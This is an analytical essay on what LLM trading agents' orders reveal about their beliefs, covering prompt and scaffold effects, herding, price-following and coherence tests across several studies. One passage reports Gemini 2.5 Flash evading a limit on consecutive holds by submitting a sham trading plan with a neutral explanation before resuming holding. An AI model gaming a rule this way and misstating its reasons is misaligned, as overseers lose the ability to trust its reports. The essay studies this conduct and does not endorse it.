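One revision to the prompt changed what the agents thought they owned. During a test, a coin called DOGPANTS crashed as the organisers eliminated it, and agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours, even though holders were due compensation. After Barton and colleagues rewrote the prompt to explain the compensation before the crash, the share of capital that agents invested rose from 42.9% to 78.0% in the affected test population. This shift is easier to defend as a change of belief than one caused by moving a sentence about fees, because a sensible trader should respond to a clearer account of what an asset pays.

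### What the owners decided

The template stayed fixed during the 21-day event, so most of the deliberate variation came from the owners. Agents spent about 2% of their available ether on a purchase at the lowest trade-size setting and about 95% at the highest. The activity slider raised the share of calls that led to a trade from 2.8% to 16.8%. If these purchases had been event contracts priced at 40 cents, and we assumed full-Kelly bet sizing, the 2% stake would imply a credence of 0.41 and the 95% stake a credence of 0.97, although the same model placed both orders.

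*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) compares this event with a second fleet's trading of perpetual futures from June to August 2026, mostly with simulated money. Each step up on the risk slider added about 0.43 to an agent's leverage. When owners named a leverage in their written strategy, the agents followed it closely, with a rank correlation of 0.84.

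Market volatility made almost no difference to leverage. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 positions into six groups by how volatile the market had been. The median leverage was 5 times in every group, although volatility in the highest group was nearly six times that in the lowest. A Kelly bettor who expects the same gain in both markets takes far less leverage in the more volatile one. Leverage in this fleet therefore reflects the settings more than the agent's view of a particular trade.

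Asking the agents to work out their risk did not change this. In 45% of decisions to open a position, they stated how far the price could move before the exchange would forcibly close it, but these positions were the same size as the others. As with the sentence about fees, a consideration can appear in the reasoning without affecting the order.

The software also influenced which assets the agents bought. Their prompts listed the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most heavily traded assets. Agents opened 290 positions in the third-ranked gainer but 160 in the fourth, which had just missed the list. Barton and colleagues estimate that a place on the list made an asset 1.75 times as likely to be chosen (interval 1.49 to 2.06), and found no difference in market conditions that would explain the effect. Many agents probably passed over the fourth-ranked asset because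 they did not notice it, so their failure to buy it is poor evidence of what they thought it was worth.

When an owner's written strategy conflicted with the activity setting, the setting mostly prevailed in DX Terminal Pro. An insistent strategy raised trading at the lowest setting from 1.51% to 3.95% of calls, still far below the rate at the highest setting. In the second fleet, written strategies routinely overrode the slider. An analyst therefore can't tell from the settings alone which instruction an agent followed.

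Barton and colleagues conclude that the scaffold around the model determines behaviour more than anything the model decides in text. Their two fleets aren't evidence that scaffolds matter more than models, because the model hardly varied within either fleet. Every agent in DX Terminal Pro ran on the same version of Qwen3, and 86 of the 91 agents active in the second fleet on one day in July ran on Qwen3.7-Plus.

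In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) combined four scaffolds with five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and ran the agents for two months on live prices with simulated portfolios. Each agent decided once a day whether to buy, sell or hold. Changing the scaffold affected the results more than changing the model, but the model also mattered. Within one scaffold, trading Tesla stock returned 40.8% with GPT-4.1 and 10.6% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Over two months, luck could explain a good part of either effect.

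Barton and colleagues also gave several leading models the same 416 recorded situations. They found no statistically significant difference in the quality of the models' decisions, but some model families repeated their choices much more consistently than others. A single order is therefore better evidence of a stable opinion for some models than for others.

### When the prompt links confidence to size

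In Alpha Arena, all the models received the same instructions, but those instructions affected how their orders should be interpreted as evidence of belief. In Nof1's early tests, some models misread the chronological order of the price data and would have taken a falling price for a rising one. If such a model bought, its order may have matched its belief, but the belief was about a price rise that never happened. Nof1 fixed this by listing the oldest data first. Some models also hesitated because the instructions used "free collateral" and "available cash" interchangeably, which Nof1 fixed by defining the terms.

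A model may also act only to get around a rule. In one test version, Nof1 allowed at most three holds in a row. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote in its reasoning that it could not hold a fourth time, so it submitted a new trading plan with a neutral explanation and then went back to holding. Anyone who read only the explanation would have thought the model had reconsidered its position.

Nof1 revised its prompt to ask for fewer, larger positions and to tie their size to the confidence score, so stakes that rise with confidence may only reflect that instruction. A researcher could test this by rerunning the same situations without the instruction. If the correlation between score and size fell from, say, 0.6 to 0.1, most of it would have come from the prompt. If it stayed near 0.6, the model would be linking the two without being told to.

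Claude might choose its confidence score to fit the position size, rather than basing the size on its confidence. In its bitcoin order, the quantity comes before the confidence score, and Claude works out the position size in its reasoning without mentioning a score. If it wrote the fields in the order in which they appear, it had already settled on 0.62 bitcoin when it gave its confidence as 0.72. Asking for the score first, or in a separate session, would test this.

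The four contests of Season 1.5 came closer to a proper comparison of scaffolds, because the same eight models traded under four sets of rules. But the rules could dictate the behavior being measured. According to ForkLog, one contest made high leverage mandatory on every trade, while Sina describes it as lifting the limits on leverage. If ForkLog is right, the leverage in that contest is not evidence of the models' conviction.

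### The same models on two exchanges

Prediction Arena ran the same models on Kalshi and Polymarket. Zhang and colleagues report that from February 9 to March 9 the models lost an average of 22.6% on Kalshi but only 1.1% on Polymarket.

The Kalshi figure, a loss of 22.6 points since February 9, is hard to reconcile with the paper's own table of results. The six accounts had lost an average of 13.8% of their starting money by February 14 and 24.0% by March 9, so they lost only about 10 percentage points in the last 23 days. To match the Kalshi figure, they would have needed to hold almost all their starting money on February 9 and then lose about 12 points in six days. Grok 4.20 was well ahead in early February, but Gemini 3 Pro had been losing money since its second day, and Grok 4.1 Fast had just fallen sharply twice.

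Over the full 57 days, the five models that traded on Polymarket lost an average of 22.6% on Kalshi, which matches the number, so Zhang and colleagues probably compared eight weeks on Kalshi with four on Polymarket. Their Polymarket average also includes Grok 4.1 Fast, which made no trades there and so lost nothing.

A fairer comparison uses the five active models and the closest dates available. These models lost an average of 1.4% on Polymarket from February 9 to March 9, while their combined Kalshi accounts shrank by about 13% from February 14 to March 9. The gap is still large, but it is about 11 percentage points instead of 21.

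Better beliefs are only one possible explanation for the difference in results between Kalshi and Polymarket. On Kalshi, the agents chose from a fixed list and held mostly weather contracts to settlement. On Polymarket, they searched the whole exchange and could filter contracts by keyword, trading volume or time to expiry. They could also store general beliefs and plans, rather than just simple notes as on Kalshi. Prices and fees differed too. With a fee of 1.75 cents on each 50-cent contract, an agent that spent $30,000 on Kalshi over several weeks would pay about $1,050 in fees, more than a tenth of its starting money. On Polymarket, it would have paid almost nothing at the time.

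The amounts at risk may also have differed. An agent that stakes very little can't lose much, however bad its forecasts are, and Zhang and colleagues don't report returns per dollar staked. GLM-4.7 won 30.9% of its settled positions on Kalshi and 10.5% on Polymarket, yet it lost only 0.09% on Polymarket, so its better return there didn't come from winning more often. Grok 4.20 did win more often on Polymarket, at 71.4%, but it made only 18 trades, so that figure must be five of seven positions or ten of fourteen.

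Not every model did better on Polymarket. In three days of paper trading, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.11% on Kalshi and 10.06% on Polymarket. To find out whether an exchange's format changes a model's probabilities, a researcher could show the agent the same event once in the Kalshi format and once in the Polymarket format, with the same rules, news and price each time.

### Five trading rules for one set of probabilities

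In Raven-Agent, the model estimates probabilities and separate software turns them into orders, so the trading rule can change while the probabilities stay fixed. Wang and colleagues used the agent's archived probabilities and market prices to calculate what five trading rules would have earned.

| Rule | Trades | Total staked | Return on stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every contract the agent thought underpriced | 58 | $580 | −10.7% |
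| The same contracts, with stakes in proportion to the edge | 58 | $580 | −55.5% |
| $10 on contracts with an edge above 5 points | 48 | $480 | −9.3% |
| Raven-Agent's filters, with $10 stakes | 42 | $420 | −4.7% |
| Raven-Agent's filters, with quarter-Kelly stakes | 42 | $820 | +15.9% |

The archived forecasts were less accurate than saying 50% every time. Wang and colleagues measured them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the contract pays and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The archived forecasts scored 0.329, and even those for contracts that passed Raven-Agent's filters scored 0.258. The agent disagreed with the market on all of these contracts, so the scores don't describe its forecasts in general.

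An agent can make money with bad forecasts. Suppose it buys ten contracts at 30 cents each, gives each an 80% chance of paying $1, and four of them pay. The agent was far too confident, and its Brier score is 0.40, but it spent $3 and collected $4 because it was right that the contracts were underpriced. Profit depends on whether the agent is on the right side of the price and how much money it puts into each contract, so a positive return is weak evidence that its probabilities were accurate.

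Because of the rules, an observer who saw only the trades could also misjudge the agent's beliefs. Raven-Agent thought 16 contracts were underpriced, but its filters removed them for reasons such as stale data, low liquidity or too much money in related contracts. The observer might take the missing purchases as agreement with the market. On the crude oil contract, the agent gave NO a probability of 0.82 at a price of 34.6 cents. If the observer assumed full-Kelly betting with a bankroll of about $1,000, a $10 stake would imply a probability of 0.35 and the quarter-Kelly stake of $181 would imply 0.46, both far below 0.82. The average stake under the last rule was about $20, so limits on order size probably reduced many of the larger stakes.

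The archive is a small sample of 59 decisions to open a position. Wang and colleagues could match only 18 real fills, so most of the returns are hypothetical. For contracts that had not yet settled, they used the market price on a fixed date instead of the outcome. They were also testing their own system against simple rules they had picked.

To gauge the role of luck, Wang and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples from the trades. The 95% interval is +3.8% to +30.0% for the last rule and −71.8% to −29.2% for stakes in proportion to the edge. These intervals are probably too narrow, because several contracts concerned related events and could win or lose together. When they added 90 trades from an earlier deployment and used $10 stakes throughout, the return was 5.9%, with an interval of −4.5% to +16.1%. The evidence that trading rules can change the result is therefore much stronger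 than the evidence that Raven-Agent's own rules are profitable.

### Which probabilities survive a change of scaffold

An analyst can test whether an implied probability belongs to the model by changing the scaffold while keeping the model and market the same. The test starts from a saved situation with one event contract, its settlement rules, the news and an empty account. The analyst reruns the model at different prices to find where it stops buying YES, then repeats this under other scaffolds. Ideally, the analyst records the order the model proposes, before software filters or resizes it.

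A model with a stable credence should respond differently to different changes:

| Change | Price at which it stops buying | Size of its stake |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a paragraph, or listing the contract in another place | Same | Same |
| Asking for bolder or more cautious trading | Same | Different |
| Clearing notes on past trades that contain no evidence about the event | Same | Possibly different |
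| Adding relevant news about the event | Different | Different |

Suppose the agent buys YES on a rate cut at 55 cents but not at 60, and there are no fees. Its implied probability is between 0.55 and 0.60. The analyst can test whether this range stays the same after moving the paragraph about fees, clearing the notes and asking for bolder trading. If the agent will pay 70 cents once the contract is at the top of the list, no single credence fits both results, and the analyst should not attribute the original range to the model.

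Chance can produce such differences too, since models often choose differently on identical prompts. With 20 runs at a given price, the share that ends in a purchase has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points. Testing one contract at ten prices under six scaffolds, with 20 runs of each combination, takes 1,200 calls. That is feasible, since Barton and colleagues replayed 3,000 saved situations before launch to compare prompts, with 60 samples for each slider level.

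Some errors will remain after every change of scaffold because they come from the model. In a separate test, MEMEbench, Barton and colleagues swapped the names of memecoins while keeping their market statistics the same, using 383 names in 18,560 calls. Models chose coins named after animals more often than others, even when their explanations cited only market data. The pattern was similar in Claude, GPT, Grok and Qwen. Moving paragraphs around would not have revealed this preference, so the analyst should also change details of the contract that don't affect the event.

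The test also needs to include relevant news, to catch programs that don't respond to evidence. A program that buys every contract under 50 cents will pass all the stability checks and fail only when it keeps buying at the same price after strong evidence against the event arrives.

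## When agents follow the price or each other

On March 1, 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents in DX Terminal Pro bought the same memecoin, FEET, within an hour. Such herding could have at least four causes. The agents all ran on the same model, so they may share its tendencies. They also saw the same market data. They may have taken the rising price as a sign that other buyers knew something, or they may have copied other traders without any view on why those traders were buying.

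The reason agents trade alike affects what an order shows about an agent's credence. If their shared model tends to favor a certain kind of coin, the orders may show what the model believes, but a thousand of them provide little more evidence about the coin than one does. If the agents learned from the price, each has a credence, but it comes partly from the market. An agent that copies others may have no opinion about the asset.

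An agent that disagrees with the market price should often move its estimate part of the way towards it, because the price reflects the opinions of people who have staked money on them.

### How much of the credence comes from the price

A simple way to model this is a weighted average in log-odds. Let w be the weight the agent puts on the price, and let its private estimate be the probability it would give without seeing the price. Then

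logit(credence) = w × logit(price) + (1 − w) × logit(private estimate).

Suppose the agent's private estimate is 0.70, YES costs 50 cents, and w is 0.8. The logit of 0.50 is 0 and the logit of 0.70 is 0.847, so the blend has a logit of 0.169, which is a probability of 0.54.

If there is no fee, the agent still buys YES, but the trade is evidence of the blend of 0.54, not of the private estimate of 0.70. A full-Kelly bettor would stake about 8% of its bankroll if its credence were the blend and 40% if it were the private estimate. If w is 1, the agent's credence always equals the price, so it never trades, whatever its private estimate.

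An analyst who knows w can work backwards from the implied probability to the private estimate, but small errors in the implied probability produce larger errors in the estimate. With w at 0.8, an implied probability of 0.53 gives a private estimate of 0.65, while 0.55 gives 0.73. An error in w also changes the result. If w is really 0.5, an implied probability of 0.54 gives a private estimate of only 0.58.

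How much weight an agent should give the market price depends on how much information the price reflects that the agent lacks. *TimeSeek* (2026) treats deferring to the market as one of a forecaster's reasonable options, along with forecasting directly and searching for information first. An agent that defers on most contracts and trades on a few may be behaving sensibly, but its log will be little evidence of what it would have believed without the market.

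### Hiding the price and asking again

To measure w, a researcher can ask the same model about the same event in two separate sessions with the same news, showing the price in only one session or a different price in each. In the example above, the agent answers 0.54 when it sees 50 cents and 0.70 when it sees 70 cents. Dividing the change in the logit of its answer by the change in the logit of the price gives w = 0.8. Showing an altered price works only if the model believes it, so the model must not be able to look up the real one.

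In *Forecasting Future Language*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 forecast 856 Kalshi contracts, both with and without seeing the market price. Each contract was about whether a company would use a particular word in its next earnings call, and each forecast used information from at least a week before the call. The paper measures accuracy with the Brier score, where lower is better.

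| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 with no news, transcript or price | 0.2635 |
| With news and the previous call's transcript | 0.1991 |
| With news, transcript and price | 0.1674 |
| The same, told to treat the price as a starting point and update it | 0.1470 |
| The market price alone | 0.1402 |
| 70% market price, 30% the forecast that updated it | 0.1392 |

GPT-5.1's forecasts clearly improved when it saw the market price, but it would have done better still by repeating that price. Its departures from the price therefore made its forecasts worse on average. The mixture in the last row beat the market by only 0.001, which could easily be luck because the 856 contracts came from just 70 earnings calls.

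The scores also allow a rough calculation of how far the model strayed from the price. If a forecast puts weight α on the market and the rest on the model, then

Brier score of the mixture = α × market's score + (1 − α) × model's score − α(1 − α) × average squared gap between the two.

With α at 0.7, and assuming all three scores cover the same contracts, the average squared gap between the model's answers and the price is about 0.0145. Taking the square root gives a typical difference of roughly 12 percentage points, so the model was far from deferring completely to the price, even though it was prompted to start from it. Calculating w would require the model's answers with and without the price for each contract, but Kim and colleagues report only averages.

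Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, ran a similar comparison on 100 Kalshi events, giving several models news, market data, both or neither. On average, forecasts made from market data alone were only slightly worse than those made from both, although adding news made forecast quality more consistent. When the models saw the price, most of their forecasts stayed close to it but were less extreme.

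Yang and colleagues describe the models' below-market forecasts as conservatism. But they compared forecasts with prices only for contracts that settled YES. A well-calibrated forecaster that knows less than the market will also give those contracts lower probabilities, so the models may just have had less information.

### Learning from other agents' trades

In a live market, nobody knows exactly what an agent should learn from the price. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) built markets where this can be calculated. Three agents traded in turn on whether a company's profits would exceed a threshold. The answer depended on three yes-or-no signals, each equally likely to be yes. No agent saw all three, but together they had enough information to determine the answer.

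In the easiest version, each agent sees one signal, and the contract pays if at least two of the three signals are yes. Suppose all three are yes. The first agent should put the probability at 0.75 and trade until the price is 75 cents. The second can learn from that price without copying the first agent. It can infer that the first saw a yes, because the price would otherwise be 25 cents. Its own signal is also yes, so it knows the contract will pay and should push the price to $1.

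In the hardest version, each agent sees the other two agents' signals but not its own, and the contract pays only if exactly two of the three signals are yes. If all three are yes, the first agent sees two yes signals and puts the probability of a payout at 0.50. The second does the same and leaves the price unchanged. The third should infer from the unchanged price that its own signal is yes and the contract is worthless. If its signal had been no, the second agent would have worked out that the contract pays and pushed the price to $1.

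In the first 1,772 markets, which used models such as GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the median market probability of the correct answer was almost 1 in the two easiest versions, 0.73 in a harder version and 0.50 in the hardest. In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These markets did better in the three easier versions but not in the hardest, where more ended near 0.50 and fewer ended with a high probability on a wrong answer.

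These results suggest that models can learn from a price when the inference is short, but when it is long, an agent's order may reflect a failure to understand what others know. A market's price can also move towards the correct value by accident. In markets with the least capable models, the price drifted towards 0.75 in both of the harder versions, although the contract paid $1 in one and nothing in the other.

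Galanis also varied the opening price, which comes close to the altered-price test. Markets opened at 30, 50 or 70 cents, and on average the opening price had no detectable effect on their final accuracy. In the hardest version, markets that opened closer to the truth had larger errors among the worst results, the opposite of what blind price-following would produce. But the opening price contained no information, so a sensible agent should ignore it, and the experiment doesn't show how much weight the same models would give a Kalshi price set by thousands of people. Human traders can be slow to correct an altered price. Galanis cites a field experiment in which Rasooly and Rozzi randomly shocked the prices in 817 prediction markets and still detected the effect 60 days later.

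### When copying hides what agents know

Copying is most damaging when agents see what others did but not why. Suppose each agent gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time, and must say yes or no in turn. After two agents have said yes, the probability that yes is correct is about 0.84. A third agent whose hint points to no lowers this to 0.70 and still says yes. From then on, every agent says yes whatever its hint, so its answer adds no information. Economists call this an information cascade. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) demonstrates cascades among language model agents that see one another's actions but not the observations behind them.

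A well-functioning market can prevent this kind of cascade. If the first two purchases push YES to 84 cents, the third agent should sell, because its credence is only 0.70, and its private hint then affects the market. This fails if the price hasn't yet adjusted to the earlier purchases, or if the agent buys because the price is rising, without checking whether it has already risen enough.

### Herding in DX Terminal Pro

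Agents bought FEET far faster than they normally traded. An agent typically traded about once every two hours across all coins, yet 45% of active agents bought FEET in a single hour, with a peak of 441 purchases in one minute. Barton and colleagues report that the agents did not communicate directly. One agent's decision could still influence the next, because each purchase raised the price and volume that later agents saw.

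Agents also sold together. In the largest wave of selling, they sold a coin called POOPCOIN 438 times, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds between sales. If half of all trades were sales, spread evenly over the 12 coins and 21 days, sales of any one coin would average about two and a half minutes apart.

Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 sell cascades, which they defined as at least ten agents selling the same coin within ten minutes. This count is harder to interpret, because ten sales could easily occur in a busy period without any agent influencing another. On the same assumptions, about four sales of each coin would occur in an average ten-minute period. A better test would compare the count with the number that the agents' ordinary trading rates would produce.

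The agents' portfolios became more alike over the event. Barton and colleagues measured overlap as the number of coins two agents both held, divided by the number that at least one of them held. The average rose from 0.304 to 0.473. Some of that increase may have come from the elimination of coins, which left the agents fewer to choose from. Two agents that each pick four coins at random have an overlap of about 0.20 with 12 coins available, and about 0.33 with eight.

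They also found that 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods when agents both bought and sold the same coin. They take this as evidence that different settings and portfolios kept one model from always trading in one direction. But a period with 400 purchases and one sale would count as two-sided, so the figure is compatible with strong herding.

Barton and colleagues think that attention to popular coins played a part and that the shared model, prompt structure and market data probably amplified it, but they don't isolate a single cause. To help separate these factors, a researcher could replay the prompts from just before the rush with the recent rise in FEET's price and volume hidden. If the agents still bought FEET, their shared model or the rest of the prompt would be the likelier explanation.

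### Separating copying from coincidence

Agents that can't see one another give a baseline for how much their positions would match without communication. Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, gave 200 agents $100,000 each in simulated money and let them trade US stocks at live prices for seven days in October 2026. The agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.6 or DeepSeek V4 Pro. For each model, one group of ten agents worked in isolation, and agents in four other groups of ten could read one another's posts or notes. Simulated orders don't move prices, so the agents could not influence one another through the market.

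All 50 Opus agents bought shares in the chip maker TSMC, including the ten isolated agents, which had no contact with any other agent. Five of those ten bought at the same price in the same second. Their shared model and inputs were enough to produce this match, though someone who saw only the trades would probably suspect copying.

Communication seemed to add to the similarity for some models. The table shows how much of their money, on average, two agents in the same group held in the same investments, excluding a fund that tracks the US stock market.

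| Model | Isolated group | Groups that could communicate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 14% | 30–40% |
| Grok | 8% | 11–44% |
| Opus | 18% | 15–31% |

GPT-6.1 Sol held almost nothing except the market fund by the end. There was only one group for each combination of model and type of communication, so a single early decision could have shaped a whole group's result. The DeepSeek pattern is the most convincing, because all four communicating groups had at least twice the overlap of the isolated group.

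Fayaz and colleagues also tested the effect of reading a particular post. Each morning, a queue started the agents at different times, in an order unrelated to their earlier trading, so only some started late enough to see another agent's new post. Seeing the post made an agent 6.8 percentage points more likely to reuse a phrase of at least eight words from it (interval 1.7 to 11.8). But it had no detectable effect on whether the agent made the same trade that morning as the agent that wrote the post. The estimate was 2.4 points (interval −4.1 to 9.3), so a moderate effect is still possible.

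Agents may thus repeat one another's words without changing their orders. Influence could also take longer than a morning to affect trades. On October 1, an agent in one DeepSeek group suggested that another sell some energy shares if oil fell below $90. By October 6, nine of the ten agents had a version of this rule in their reasoning, and no other DeepSeek group used it.

Another case shows why the isolated groups and separate channels matter. All ten agents in one Opus group adopted the same threshold for a measure of credit risk, and three said they had taken it from the message board. But in another Opus group, nine of ten agents chose the same number even though nobody there had posted it. An agent's account of where it got an idea can therefore be a poor guide to whether it would have reached the idea alone.

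### Why many agents are not many witnesses

If 3,505 people independently estimate a probability, their average will usually be much more accurate than one person's estimate. If they all read the same mistaken article, it may be hardly better. Let n be the number of agents and r the average correlation between their errors. If each agent's error is about the same size, then

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

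The effective number of agents is the number of independent agents whose average would be as precise as the group's. With 3,505 agents and an illustrative correlation of r = 0.2 between them, it is 3,505/(1 + 3,504 × 0.2), or about five. It can't exceed 1/r by much, however many agents join.

| Correlation between errors | 10 agents | 3,505 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3,505 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 97 |
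| 0.05 | 6.9 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The correlation r is between the agents' errors. Ten agents may all buy YES because the evidence is overwhelming, so the overlap between the DX Terminal Pro portfolios isn't enough to estimate r. That requires many events with known outcomes, which memecoins don't provide.

Following the price can make r very high. Suppose each agent puts 80% weight on the same price and 20% on its own private estimate. If the price and the private estimates all have independent errors of the same size in log-odds, the errors in the agents' credences have a correlation of 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. The effective number is then about 1.06, even for thousands of agents, because they are mostly repeating the price.

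Copied claims cause the same problem. In one of Fayaz and colleagues' DeepSeek groups, an agent mistook an article about a March attack for fresh news and cited it as a reason to hold energy shares. A second agent republished the claim within minutes, and a third used it in its reasoning. All three were relying on the first agent's mistake, so their agreement was not independent evidence. A fourth agent checked the claim and published a correction, but the first kept describing a new attack in its notes for days after receiving it.

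The same arithmetic applies to one agent's many trades. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows how a forecaster can do well by making the same extreme guess every time, using an example in which a hidden fair coin decides whether a whole series of later flips lands heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. The correlation between any two later flips is only 1/9, but a million of them give only as much information about the overall chance of heads as nine independent flips. A model that guessed one election or market crash correctly could likewise win on dozens of related contracts.

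In real trading data from their second fleet, Barton and colleagues found that treating each position as independent made their uncertainty intervals about 2.5 times too narrow, because positions opened on the same day depend on the same market moves. After correcting for this, 6,400 positions provide about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. With roughly 136 positions a day, a correlation of only 0.04 between same-day positions would be enough to cause that reduction.

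### What agreement between model families adds

Agreement between models from different developers is better evidence than agreement between copies of one model, but how much better depends on what the models share. If 40 agents run on one model and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent agents is about two. If the agents instead come from four families of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family and 0.2 between families, the effective number is 3.5. With no correlation between families, it would be 7.3.

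Different model families sometimes disagree. In Fayaz and colleagues' isolated groups, all ten Opus agents bought TSMC, compared with five of the DeepSeek agents and two of the Grok agents. The Opus agents' unanimity was therefore partly due to their model, and wasn't just the obvious response to the news. But even these groups were not fully separate, since all four families used the same set of models for research.

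Ding and colleagues found that four leading models made similar forecasts for the 2026 World Cup and failed to beat the betting market. The models may have drawn on the same public information about the teams, so the similarity doesn't show that they reached their forecasts independently. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) found that models' trading strategies in laboratory asset markets varied less than people's, and that the models mostly kept prices near the asset's known value. The models had good reason to agree in those markets, since the correct value could be calculated.

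Agreement between model families would be stronger evidence if they had made their forecasts without seeing the price, searched for news separately, and had no access to one another's answers. It could then help rule out a quirk that the other families don't share, such as one model's tendency to favor coins named after animals. It still couldn't rule out a mistake that all the models had learned from similar training data.

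Finding out what one model believes requires different evidence from finding out whether an event will happen. Repeated runs of Qwen3 provide little independent evidence about the value of FEET, because they all share Qwen3's mistakes. But if Qwen3 tends to overrate such coins, that tendency is part of what a researcher studying its beliefs is trying to measure, and averaging across model families would hide it. The best evidence of Qwen3's credence comes from rerunning it with the price hidden, then with the price shown.

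## Checking positions for coherence and against stated probabilities

Showing that an agent's credences contradict each other takes at least two purchases, though one can show that a credence is badly mistaken. If a winning contract pays $1, an agent that buys YES on a rate cut for 60 cents and NO on the same cut for 60 cents loses 20 cents whatever the bank does. Contracts on related events can also guarantee a loss, but it is harder to spot. An analyst can search a trading record for such losses and separately compare the agent's purchases with the probabilities it stated, since an agent may pass either check and fail the other.

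### The Dutch-book test

A set of probabilities is coherent if at least one probability distribution produces all of them. De Finetti proved that this holds exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against them. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) apply the theorem by treating each probability a model states as a price at which it would buy or sell, then calculating the largest profit an opponent could guarantee.

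The calculation starts with a list of the finest outcomes that the events distinguish. Let M_ij be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't, let p_i be the model's probability for event i, and let b_i be the number of $1 contracts the opponent buys on that event, with a negative number for a sale. In outcome j the opponent makes

Σ_i b_i (M_ij − p_i).

The opponent wants the worst of these results to be as good as possible. That means choosing the bets b_i and a number t to

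maximise t, with Σ_i b_i (M_ij − p_i) ≥ t for every outcome j and Σ_i |b_i| ≤ 1.

The second condition limits the opponent to one contract in total. Without it, an opponent who could guarantee a cent could guarantee a million dollars by betting more. The problem is a linear program, which computers solve quickly when the list of outcomes is short. If the best t is zero, the probabilities are coherent.

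In one of Andrews and Sarkar's examples, a model assigned probabilities to ranges of a stock's next-day return, measured in standard deviations. It gave 0.4000 to the range from −1 to 0, 0.3833 to the range from 0 to 1, and 0.8167 to the range from −1 to 1. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.7833. An opponent can buy a third of a contract on each narrow range and sell a third of a contract on the wide one. The payouts cancel in every outcome, and the opponent keeps (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3, or about 1.1 cents.

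The guaranteed profit also measures how far the probabilities are from being coherent. Adding 0.0111 to the probability of each narrow range and subtracting 0.0111 from that of the wide range makes the narrow ranges' total equal the wide range's probability, at about 0.806. No coherent set of probabilities is closer, if distance is the largest change to any single probability.

A perfect coherence score is not evidence of accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is coherent. The score also depends on which questions the model answers, because adding an event can raise the guaranteed profit but never lower it.

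### How coherent models' stated probabilities are

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 combinations of a stock and a date in late 2025. Each model saw the stock's returns over the previous 60 trading days and estimated the chance that the next day's return would fall in a given range. Andrews and Sarkar divided the possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events, and asked about each event in a fresh session so the model couldn't see its other answers. Across all the variations they tried, they collected 365,100 answers.

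The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. A program that answered 50% to all 14 questions would score 0.25, so Mistral's answers were only slightly more coherent than the program's. GPT-OSS-120B was usually close to coherent, but the guaranteed profit reached 0.01 or more in 6 of the 100 cases, and rounding could account for at most 0.00005 of it.

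Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. Models with more coherent answers tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91). Some models may have learned the outcomes in training, which makes the accuracy comparison less reliable but doesn't affect the coherence test.

Part of the contrast comes from how the two measures work. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends an earlier proof that replacing incoherent probabilities with the nearest coherent ones reduces the squared error whatever happens. The error falls by at least the square of the distance between the two sets of probabilities. For an inconsistency of 0.199, that is a total of at least 0.04 across the 14 events, or about 0.003 per event. The actual improvement could be larger, but an inconsistency that would ruin a trader may barely affect a Brier score.

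Questions with more logical connections produced more incoherence. When Andrews and Sarkar added questions about two stocks together, GPT-OSS-120B's guaranteed profit rose by 0.0024, more than its whole score on the original questions. In a separate experiment with the number of events fixed, sets with closer logical connections were still less coherent, so the rise was not just due to asking more questions.

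Irrelevant notes in the prompt also raised incoherence, by as much as a factor of ten. The notes included "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70%. The largest increases came from two notes, one saying that the user felt optimistic about the stock and the other that the user's gut feeling put the probability at around 70%.

The gut feeling can easily cause contradictions because the same note accompanied every question, including questions about an event and its opposite. If a model moves each answer a tenth of the way towards 70%, the two probabilities add up to 1.04 instead of 1. That alone allows a guaranteed profit of 0.02, ten times GPT-OSS-120B's usual score.

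Random variation between repetitions explains little of this model's incoherence across different questions. When each question was repeated five times, 95% of the model's answers were identical every time, and averaging the repetitions reduced the incoherence only modestly.

Asking GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events at once removed nearly all of the incoherence. The model may have a coherent view that it can express only when it considers the events together, or it may just be good at making a list of numbers add up. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and Andrews and Sarkar ran it on only one model.

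Dragonevskiy found another kind of inconsistency in small models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Their answers were close to coherent within one question format, but a bettor could make a guaranteed profit of up to 0.15 by betting across formats, or on both a claim and its negation. Learning to predict text could cause this. Suppose half the writers in the training data assert a claim and the other half, who write in a different style, deny it. A perfect predictor of that text will give the claim a higher probability when the question is in the first group's style, even though the style of a question is no evidence about the claim.

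A model can also become coherent in an unhelpful way, by being certain of everything, which makes it easy to avoid contradictions. At 7 billion parameters, some of Dragonevskiy's models had almost no measured incoherence but were nearly certain of most of their answers.

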